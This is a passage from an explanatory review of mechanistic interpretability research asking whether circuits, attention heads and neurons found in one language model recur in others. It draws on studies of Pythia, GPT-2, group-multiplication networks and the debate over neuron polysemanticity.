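Trott then tested position and development on perhaps the simplest component, a "1-back" head, which attends from each token to the one before it. The models came from Pythia, an open family whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. Trott used nine random seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), for a total of 36 networks trained on the same data. Trott ran sentences from ten English stories through each network at 16 checkpoints, most of them from the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps.

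With $A_h(i,j)$ for the share of attention that head $h$ directs from token $i$ to token $j$, the score for a sentence of $n$ tokens is

$$R_h = \frac{A_h(2,1) + A_h(3,2) + \dots + A_h(n,\,n-1)}{n-1}$$

The sum starts with the second token because the first has nothing before it. If a head gives 90%, 80% and 70% of its attention to the previous token in a four-token sentence, it scores 0.8, the average of the three. Trott tracked the highest-scoring head in each network to follow development.

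In all four sizes, strong 1-back attention appeared at around 1,000 steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Trott also correlated the scores over training for every pair of networks. The average correlation was 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between networks of different sizes. These correlations add little to the finding of shared timing, because any two curves that stay low and then climb at about the same time will correlate strongly. There were also systematic differences by size, with the heads appearing slightly earlier, strengthening faster and reaching a higher peak in larger models.

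The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter networks, the heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, 1-back attention showed some sign of peaking in the middle layers, and later layers had less of it on average. The positional results also changed when Trott measured 1-back attention differently, but the developmental results did not.

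Trott's main caveat is that the experiment measured where heads attend, not what effect they have. A head can attend to the previous token without the model using the information it copies, and checking whether the model uses it would take an intervention such as ablation. So the study supports a claim about when heads with similar attention patterns appear, but it doesn't test whether those heads have the same function, which is the one axis on which two models must match to have the same mechanism.

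Trott also answers the objection that one simple head in one family is a narrow test. The choice was deliberate, Trott replies, because if generalisation is a realistic goal, it should at least succeed between models of a single design trained from different random seeds. Others might object that automated tools will soon map the circuits in each new model, so nobody will need to extrapolate. Trott thinks researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how the maps resemble each other, and that being able to say what makes two models alike is itself a measure of progress. Even if function is enough to establish that two circuits are the same, Trott argues, the other axes can still strengthen confidence in the match.

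The practical objection, that most developers release neither models trained from extra random seeds nor checkpoints, is harder to answer. Trott agrees, and adds that existing models are not a representative sample of possible ones, because companies and laboratories built them for their own purposes. The suggested approach is to use the available open model families and match the question to the data. A study of position, for example, does not need checkpoints.

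### One task, two explanations

Testing the functional axis requires knowing what a component does. Researchers have disagreed about this even for a network with one hidden layer, trained on a task they understood completely.

The task comes from group theory, the study of how operations combine. There are 120 ways to rearrange five items, and doing one rearrangement and then another always has the same effect as a single one of the 120. Given two rearrangements, the network has to output that single equivalent. There are only 14,400 possible input pairs, so researchers can test every one.

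Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that such networks multiply matrices. Mathematicians can assign each element of a group a matrix $\rho$ so that multiplying the matrices mirrors combining the elements, $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. Such an assignment is called a representation. On this account the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer $c$ by

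$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

where $c^{-1}$ is the element that undoes $c$, and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest for the right answer, because everything then cancels to the identity matrix.

Adding hours on a clock is a simpler case. Each hour is a rotation by 30 degrees, and a rotation by $\theta$ has trace $2\cos\theta$. For nine o'clock plus five hours, subtracting the correct answer, 2, leaves a rotation of $(9+5-2) \times 30 = 360$ degrees, which has a trace of 2, the maximum. Subtracting 3 instead leaves a rotation of 330 degrees, which has a trace of 1.73.

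A group has several basic representations, and a network can use any combination that gives the right answers. Chughtai and colleagues found their algorithm in networks of two architectures trained on seven groups. But when they trained 50 networks on the five-item task, changing only the random seed, the networks differed in which representations they used and how many. They therefore distinguished two forms of the universality hypothesis. Their evidence supported the weak form, that networks share underlying principles, and counted against the strong form, that networks share specific features and circuits.

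Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but found a different mechanism. On their account, the network checks facts such as whether a particular item ends up in a particular place. The rearrangements that share such a fact form a set called a coset. In the neuron they use as an illustration, each of the two inputs contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, and the contributions add up to zero if and only if the combined rearrangement belongs to the coset. Twenty-five of these facts, one for each pairing of an item with a place, are enough to identify the answer.

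They backed this with interventions. The network's activation function sets negative sums to zero, so each neuron misses some of the cases where the contributions don't cancel. If the coset account is right, a function that makes negative sums positive should work better. When they made that change, accuracy stayed at 100% and the remaining error shrank, which doesn't follow from the matrix account. They also argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fitted cosets equally well, and they could not reproduce the rest.

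Lan and colleagues cite these two contradictory peer-reviewed studies in their call for auditing. A third study, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), found a structure that both had missed. The matrices shuffle a small set of vectors stored in the network's weights. For rearrangements of four items, for instance, the vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and each matrix moves corners onto corners. The network therefore contains the representations that Chughtai and colleagues saw. It also contains the cosets, because all the rearrangements that send one corner to the same place form a coset, and a neuron that depends on where that corner goes has the same value for all of them. Both earlier papers had correctly described individual neurons, but neither had precisely explained how the neurons combine to produce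 the answer.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning each into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy without running every input. The program must assume the worst case wherever the explanation has a gap, which weakens the guarantee. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any of the 100 networks trained on the five-item task. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half the networks, and inspection showed that many of those deviated from the explanation. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained, though all of them had both of the properties that the earlier papers reported.

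They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be right, and the results went in the same direction as before. In this case, passing those tests was therefore weak evidence for the coset account, although failing them would have been strong evidence against it. The proofs have the opposite weakness, in that a poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the program may have been too pessimistic.

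Published explanations of how networks do clock arithmetic also conflicted, and researchers have since reconciled them in a similar way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) replaces cosets with "approximate cosets", whose members behave similarly without being strictly equivalent, and finds one algorithm behind the different accounts. This preserves universality by describing the networks more abstractly, but the shared description leaves out how the weights of any one network carry out the computation.

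### When several explanations fit

More evidence helped settle the group dispute. In other cases, incompatible explanations pass every test that is standard in the field. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this non-identifiability, by analogy with statistical models whose parameters cannot be determined uniquely from the data.

Méloux and colleagues demonstrated this with XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Both give the same outputs through different intermediate steps. They trained a network to compute XOR using two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough that they could go through the possible circuits one by one.

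Many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit allowed several consistent interpretations of what its neurons compute. The reverse approach was to start from two candidate algorithms and search the network for each. Both fitted perfectly, meaning that changing an intermediate value in the algorithm always had the same effect as the matching change in the network. Each algorithm also fitted in more than one place in the network.

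The problem seems to extend beyond the six-neuron network to language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports signs of it in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. That study also found that two standard ways of disabling neurons, setting them to zero and replacing their activations with those from other inputs, gave completely different results for which neurons mattered.

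Two models may work in the same way even if researchers find circuit P in one and circuit Q in the other, because a different search might have found Q in the first model too. Finding P in both models doesn't establish that they work in the same way, since other explanations may fit equally well and those may differ between the models.

This matters less if the circuits are different descriptions of one computation, because a researcher can then use any of them. But sometimes the circuits are not interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis, and the resulting circuits could not replace one another. Testing for interchangeability requires comparing what the circuits do, because circuits that share many parts can still function differently. Rai and colleagues' circuits, for example, had many edges in common even when they failed on each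 other's prompts.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses to the problem of non-unique explanations. Researchers could accept any explanation that lets them predict and control a model's behaviour, adopt stricter criteria, or require several kinds of evidence at once. The first option is reasonable for work on a single model. It is riskier when applying an explanation to a second model, because two explanations that make identical predictions about the first may make different predictions about the second.

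That disagreement can also help researchers choose between explanations of a single network. The five-item task has two representations of the same size, and Chughtai and colleagues' 50 networks learned one of them far more often than the other. The matrix account doesn't explain why. On Wu and colleagues' account, the common one requires at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100. Across all the representations, the smaller the vector set a representation needs, the more often networks learned it.

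### Comparing models without explaining them

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) addresses non-identifiability by comparing families of networks instead of individual circuits. It counts two mechanisms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Researchers can estimate this "interpretive equivalence" without writing either mechanism down.

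Their procedure starts by making variants of each model. It alters components that do not affect the task, so each variant should keep the original mechanism. It then measures how well a linear formula can translate one network's activations into another's, and checks whether two variants of model 1 are closer to each other than to a variant of model 2. If the models share a mechanism, this should happen only about half the time. With $p_1$ for the share of trials in which it does happen, and $p_2$ for the same share with the models' roles reversed, the score is

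$$\text{congruity} = 1 - |p_1 + p_2 - 1|$$

Shares of 50% and 50% give a score of 1, and shares of 100% and 100% give 0. (Shares of 100% and 0% would also give 1, even though the models would be easy to tell apart, so it is worth checking the two shares separately.)

To calibrate the score on networks with known mechanisms, Sun and Toneva wrote six by hand that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They generated 100 variants of each. Pairs with the same mechanism scored high. Pairs with different sorting mechanisms averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting and a counting mechanism averaged 0.01, so the score reflects broad similarities as well as exact matches.

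Sun and Toneva also tested the congruity score on the indirect-object task with John and Mary. Earlier circuit studies had found one mechanism in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one across the Pythia models. The scores fit this finding, averaging 0.73 within GPT-2, 0.92 within Pythia, and 0.13 between the two families. If this holds up, a researcher could explain how the 160-million-parameter Pythia does this task and apply the explanation to the 2.8-billion-parameter one. However, two of the cross-family pairs scored higher than the others, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why.

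They also prove when similar activations imply similar mechanisms. Simplified, their upper bound is

$$d_{\text{mechanism}} \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{activations}} + \text{error terms}$$

where each $d$ is a distance between the two models and $\kappa$ is the greatest distance between two implementations of the same mechanism. If someone describes a mechanism so loosely that very different networks count as implementing it, $\kappa$ is large and similar activations guarantee little. A second bound covers the opposite case, in which large differences in activations imply different mechanisms, provided that small changes to a circuit do not cause large changes in its activations.

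The method still depends on the experimenter's choices. Someone has to identify the components that do not matter for the task, and the GPT-2 and Pythia comparison took its list of these from the earlier circuit studies. The kinds of alterations the experimenter allows also determine how fine-grained the comparison is. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that equivalence alone does not reveal what the shared mechanism is, so researchers still have to work it out in at least one of the models.

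## Which findings recur across models?

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) separates four ways two networks can resemble each other: in their answers, the steps that lead to those answers, the information their activations hold, and what their individual components do. The evidence differs a lot between these levels. Researchers have repeatedly found certain attention heads across language models, but most neurons have no close counterpart even in a network of the same design trained on the same data.

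### Attention heads

Induction heads, which continue repeated text, are the best-documented recurring component. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described them in 2022 after studying transformers ranging from toy models with a few layers to models with 13 billion parameters. The heads formed early in training, just as the models abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later text. Interventions showed that the heads caused this improvement in small models without MLPs, but the evidence for larger models was mostly correlational.

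Trott later found that the previous-token heads that induction heads rely on appeared at about the same point in training in all four sizes of Pythia network studied. The similarity may extend beyond transformers. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) cite a comparison that found similar mechanisms in transformers and in Mamba, which has no attention heads.

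Induction heads may be unusually likely to recur across models. Names and phrases repeat in almost any text, so every language model gains from learning to continue them, and a circuit of two attention heads can do this. There is less reason to expect other models to share the mechanism behind a behaviour that depends on how one company trained its assistant.

### Single neurons

Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching neurons in five GPT-2 small models and five GPT-2 medium models, which other researchers had trained on the same data from different random seeds. These conditions favoured finding matches, so if neurons did not match here, they would be even less likely to match between models with different designs or data.

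They ran 100 million tokens of text through the networks. For each neuron in one network, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated with it most strongly. With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match can look good without meaning much, so they subtracted a baseline. This was the best correlation with random mixtures of a layer's neurons. Averaged over the four other networks, the result is the neuron's excess correlation:

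$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{\,m}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron in network $m$ and $\bar{\rho}$ is the correlation with a random mixture. They called a neuron universal if the result exceeded 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was also about 1.3% in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, and 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

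Most of the universal neurons had a clear interpretation. One fired when the previous token contained a comma, another fired in medical text, and another made the model less likely to output a number between 1700 and 2050. They were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons that detect something specific.

Gurnee and colleagues say that there is no principled threshold for universality, and the choice of threshold changes how many neurons count as universal. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the analysis on five GPT-2 small networks at three checkpoints. At the last checkpoint, three quarters of the way through training, 11.3% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% passed 0.5 and 2.4% passed 0.6.

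Their study also tracked universal neurons across training checkpoints. At the 0.5 threshold, the share of neurons that were universal rose only slightly, from 4.7% at the first checkpoint to 5.7% at the last, and over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint remained so at the next. In the last two layers, more than 90% remained universal.

When Nandan and colleagues then set the universal neurons to zero, the model's predictions changed substantially. Setting all the other neurons to zero changed them very little. This would mean that GPT-2 small makes nearly the same predictions without about 95% of its MLP neurons, which is surprising enough to need an independent check.

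The networks could still share many concepts despite the low percentages. Two networks could represent the same concept with different combinations of neurons, and a comparison of single neurons would miss it. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks learned the same small subspaces but divided them along different directions. Even so, the low percentages mean that we can infer almost nothing about other models from a claim about one numbered neuron.

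### Circuits through training and scale

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed whole circuits over 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For the indirect-object task with John and Mary, individual components changed during training, but the algorithm they carried out stayed the same. Circuits in larger models had more components and were more stable. In some cases, though, a circuit's components shifted significantly even late in training. The paper concludes that circuits from small, fully trained models can be informative about larger models and longer training runs.

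Every model in that study came from one family. In Sun and Toneva's later comparison, GPT-2 and Pythia scored as having different mechanisms for the same task, which suggests that the model family matters.

Pythia's training run was also short by later standards. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, an open model trained on about 4 trillion tokens, more than 13 times as many as Pythia. It measured "reuse", which reflects how consistently the same components matter across different examples of a task. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task, and then fell mostly between 76 billion and 399 billion tokens. After that, reuse was 19% to 26% on the indirect-object task and lower on the other four tasks. In the final phase of training, which used selected data, it fell to 7% on the indirect-object task and rose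 to about 30% on a multiple-choice task about colours.

The high early figures are poor evidence of a shared mechanism, because for much of the run the model did little better than chance on three of the five tasks. The later figures are consistent with the Pythia result, since an algorithm can stay the same while the components that carry it out vary. But given these figures, a list of components found at one checkpoint may no longer be right at a later one.

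### Similar activations before the "decision point"

Another approach is to compare activations directly, without looking for any circuit. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, did this for 14 assistant models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters:

- Qwen-2.5 in four sizes (1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B);
- Gemma-1-2B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B;
- Llama-3.2-3B and Nemotron-8B;
- SmolLM2-1.7B, Phi-3.5-Mini, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B and InternLM-2.5-7B.

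Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B were added to check some results at a larger scale. Each model answered 800 problems, 200 each on mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations.

Activations from two models can't be compared number by number, because the vectors may have different lengths and their entries don't correspond. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) gets around this by measuring whether the problems that have similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations, with one row per problem and every column shifted to average zero. Then

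$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1.

In an invented example, three models each produce a single-number activation for each of three problems. Model 1's activations are (2, −1, −1) and model 2's are (−20, 10, 10). Their CKA is 1 because both models separate the first problem from the other two, and multiplying all of a model's values by a nonzero constant, even a negative one, doesn't change CKA. Model 3's activations are (−1, 2, −1), which separate the second problem from the others, so its CKA with model 1 is only $(-3)^2/(6 \times 6) = 0.25$.

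Usama and Chang split each model's layers at a "decision point", the first layer at which a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Representational similarity (CKA), averaged over all 91 pairs of the 14 models, was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that findings about how models process inputs, such as those on induction heads and factual recall, should carry over to other models, while findings about reasoning circuits in late layers probably won't.

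They did not transfer a circuit to test this, and their results give several reasons for caution. Untrained networks, with random weights, had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. A score of 0.875 is therefore close to the average for untrained networks, which have no induction circuit. Similar designs and the same inputs seem to be enough to produce a high score.

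It is also unclear whether a model settles on its answer at the decision point, which is the first point where a probe can predict whether the answer will be correct. The models seem to make little use of the information the probe detects. Removing it from the activations changed 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in a less strict one. In a separate analysis, the average CKA in deep layers was 0.917, which is hard to reconcile with the CKA of 0.274 after the decision point.

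A simpler explanation for low similarity in late layers could be that the models begin their answers with different words. The comparison used activations at the last token of the input, where the final layers predict the first token of the answer. If one model tends to open with "The" and another with "Let's", their late activations could differ even if they solve the problem in the same way.

Some late-layer findings recur, at least between networks of one design. Gurnee and colleagues found many late-layer neurons that raise or lower the probability of a particular set of tokens, such as single digits or second-person pronouns. Nandan and colleagues found that universal neurons were most persistent in the last layers. Both results are evidence against the rule that only early-layer findings transfer, though neither shows that late circuits carry over between model families.

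The study better supports the more modest claim that similar activations do not imply similar reasoning. CKA was higher on problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to use similar ones, but acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result.

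### Two attention designs

Usama and Chang also tested whether single attention heads matter equally in different models. An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position it can read from, which determines how much of each position's value vector it brings over. Every head has its own queries, keys and values in multi-head attention, while grouped-query attention saves memory when the model generates text by having groups of heads share keys and values.

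They set one head at a time to zero, at three depths in each of six models, and counted how many of 30 correct answers changed. These are the results for the most influential head in each model:

| Model | Design, as labelled in the study | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Multi-head | 63% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Multi-head | 47% |
| Gemma-1-2B | Multi-head | 43% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Multi-head | 43% |
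| Gemma-2-2B | Grouped-query | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Grouped-query | 20% |

Usama and Chang take this as a sign that findings from multi-head models may not transfer to grouped-query ones. The evidence is thin, because only two of the models are grouped-query and, with 30 problems, a rate of 20% is six changed answers. Removing a whole head also disrupts the model broadly, so the rates measure how much a head matters but don't identify what it does.

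Three of the labels also appear to be wrong. The published specifications of Qwen-2.5 list 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads for the 1.5B model, and 16 and 2 for the 3B model, which makes both grouped-query. In Gemma-1-2B, all the heads share a single set of keys and values. With these corrections, SmolLM2 is the only multi-head model, and its 47% falls within the 20% to 63% range of the models with shared keys and values, so the contrast between the two designs disappears.

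### Predicting one model's circuit from another's

Shao and colleagues tested transfer more directly. They used the circuit in a small model to predict which components matter in a larger one from the same family. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give every attention head and MLP in the small model a score for how much it contributes to a task. Llama-3 1B has 528 of these components.
2. Multiply the scores by a matrix $W$ to get a predicted score for each component of the larger model. Llama-3 3B has 700.
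3. Convert each predicted score into a number $m_j$ between 0 and 1, and run the larger model on a corrupted prompt while mixing in activations from the clean prompt:

$$\tilde{A}_j = m_j A_j^{\text{clean}} + (1-m_j)A_j^{\text{corrupt}}$$

4. Adjust $W$ until the output is close to the output on the clean prompt, with a penalty for restoring too many components.

The researchers can then apply the same $W$ to a task they did not train it on. The table gives the results from Llama-3 1B to 3B, with $W$ trained on the other five tasks each time. The researchers scored each prediction by keeping only the larger model's top-ranked components, measuring faithfulness, and combining the results over many circuit sizes. A random ranking scored 0.25. In the control, they scrambled the small model's scores, so any success had to come from $W$ rather than the small model's circuit.

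| Task | Circuit search in the 3B model itself | Prediction from the 1B model | Control with scrambled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Multiple choice | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The predictions beat the random ranking on every task. On subtraction and multiple choice, they did almost no better than random when the small model's scores were scrambled, so information about its circuit carried over. On the easy science questions, the scrambled version still reached 0.40, so most of the apparent success there did not depend on the small model's circuit.

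The predictions averaged 0.44, better than the 0.38 from searching for the circuit directly in the larger model. That advantage comes entirely from arithmetic, where the direct search did no better than a random ranking. On the other four tasks, the direct search did better, averaging 0.44 compared with 0.41 for the predictions.

Transfer was weaker when the gap between models was larger, and much weaker in the Qwen-2.5 family. Size alone probably doesn't explain the Qwen result, since two of the Qwen models have almost the same number of components (360 and 364). Shao and colleagues did not test transfer from one family to another.

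The method avoids a separate circuit search for each new task, but training $W$ requires running the larger model and changing its activations. Someone with only a small open model therefore cannot use it to predict a circuit in a chatbot whose weights are private.

### A lesson from one vision model

Findings can also spread through a field before anyone knows how general they are. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) calls the study of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, the original project of mechanistic interpretability. Researchers found clear features in the model's early layers, including the curve detectors described in *Zoom In*. They also found polysemantic neurons, which respond to seemingly unrelated things. The most famous responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

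Superposition became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts. It holds that concepts share neurons because a model has too few neurons to give each concept its own. This idea also became a major reason for using sparse autoencoders. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* later applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1, where they split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features and found curve detectors that earlier work had missed.

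In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the AI company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. It attributes the confusing late layers of InceptionV1 mainly to flaws in the model's architecture, and argues that weak tools made the problem look worse.

The main evidence comes from Cammarata, who retrained versions of InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that later became common. In the last layer, 99% to 100% of neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. Of the two explanations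 for superposition, this counts against lack of room, which predicts that smaller networks would mix more unrelated things.

The retraining changed the architecture but kept size and data fixed, so it is good evidence that architecture mattered in this model. The result depends on a judgement about which neurons are easy to interpret, and it may not hold for other networks. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay written before this dispute, notes that every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic image or text models had found polysemantic ones. In one large effort, GPT-4 produced short explanations that worked reasonably well for only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons in GPT-2.

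Cammarata, who started that effort while at OpenAI, thinks newer models and better tools lead to different findings. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) had one main job and about 7% had two related jobs. Many apparent mixtures were extensions of one idea. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata cautions that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations count.

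Other researchers were divided. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three sceptical reactions to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

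In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provided more detailed evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of neurons, another model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

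Those sparsity figures come from one model, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token for their loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. All four families of models that don't use mixture-of-experts showed the same pattern. Explaining a single token therefore involves more neurons in a larger model, even though they are a smaller share of the total. The shares are far above the 5% that one might expect from Nandan and colleagues' ablation of GPT-2. However, inneratom-ai has not yet tested Cammarata's central claim, that neurons have one main job.

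Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, came closer to testing that by examining what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes "John" more likely in two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

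Cammarata could be right about neurons even if superposition occurs elsewhere in the model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where compression is much more necessary, but not in MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If so, researchers who study directions in the residual stream would still need tools to separate features.

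### What five models can show

If Cammarata is right, researchers mistook a property of one architecture for a general property of neural networks. Testing more models reduces the risk of this mistake, but more slowly than one might expect.

Suppose that researchers draw five models at random from the reference class and find a mechanism in all five. If a share $p$ of the class lacks the mechanism, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^5$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

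$$(1-p)^5 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.45$$

Finding a mechanism in all five models tested is compatible with anywhere from 0% to 45% of models lacking it. If one of the five lacks it, the upper limit rises to about 66%.

| Models tested, all with the mechanism | Share of models that could still lack it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 29 | 10% |
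| 59 | 5% |

The formula assumes independent draws, but models from one family are not independent. Trott's 36 networks share a design and a training set, so for a claim about language models in general they are closer to a single draw than to 36 independent draws, which would give a limit of 8%. The 23 models in inneratom-ai's study include four families of non-expert models, and all four showed the same trend. If each family counts as one draw, the limit is 53%. Usama and Chang's 91 pairs are not independent either, because they all come from the same 14 models.

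Researchers use models whose weights they can download, so their sample is not random and excludes many of the best-known commercial models. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether Goodfire's techniques apply to models with unpublished architectures, but considers it reasonable to expect that some of the work will transfer. Researchers can sometimes rerun a method on open models after someone has used it on a closed one, as they did with the Jacobian lens, which came from research on Claude. But a success there leaves the other closed models untested.

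Limited computing power further narrows the choice of models. Shao and colleagues note that most circuit discovery has used models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Usama and Chang ran most of their study on a single graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory. Researchers also leave out models that can't do the task, as Rai and colleagues did. That is sensible as long as they state that their claims cover only models that can do it.

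Testing more models of the same kind does not correct for this selection. Even a hundred small open models provide little evidence about large closed ones, and the percentages in the table do not apply to those. With the same number of models, researchers learn more about language models in general by varying the developer, training data, architecture and size than by adding random seeds. Even without random sampling, one model that can do the task but lacks the mechanism is enough to refute a claim about all models.

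## What happened when a finding on Claude was tested on other models?

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models use a small part of their internal activity to hold the concepts they are reasoning with, and that a new method that takes little compute can read those concepts as words. Outsiders can't download Claude's weights, so they can't repeat the experiments on the same models. But Anthropic released its code, and other people tried the method on open models. On Qwen some tests worked and others failed, and on GPT-2 the method did worse than an older one.

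### The Jacobian lens

The simplest way to read an activation from the middle of a network is the logit lens, which treats it as if it came from the last layer and converts it into logits. This works fairly well in late layers but often gives nonsense in earlier ones, because the network encodes information differently at different depths.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, add a correction for this. They ask how a tiny change to the activation at one layer would change the final vector, both at the same token and at every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix that holds all these rates of change. It differs from prompt to prompt, so they average it:

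$$J_\ell = \operatorname{average}\left(\frac{\partial h_{L,s}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right), \qquad s \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at token position $t$, $L$ is the last layer, and $s$ is the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, drawn from text like the data used in pretraining. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own final steps:

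$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where norm is a rescaling and $W_U$ turns the final vector into logits. The result is a ranked list of tokens. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the formula gives the logit lens.

To see what the averaging does, suppose that moving an activation along one direction raises the score of "eight" by 3 on a prompt about spiders, but changes it by 0 and −3 on two other prompts. The average is 0, so the lens does not link this direction to "eight". If another direction raises the score of "spider" by 3, 1 and 2 on the same prompts, the average is 2, so the lens links that direction to "spider". The lens therefore finds directions that tend to make the model say a word in many contexts, even if the model isn't about to say that word now.

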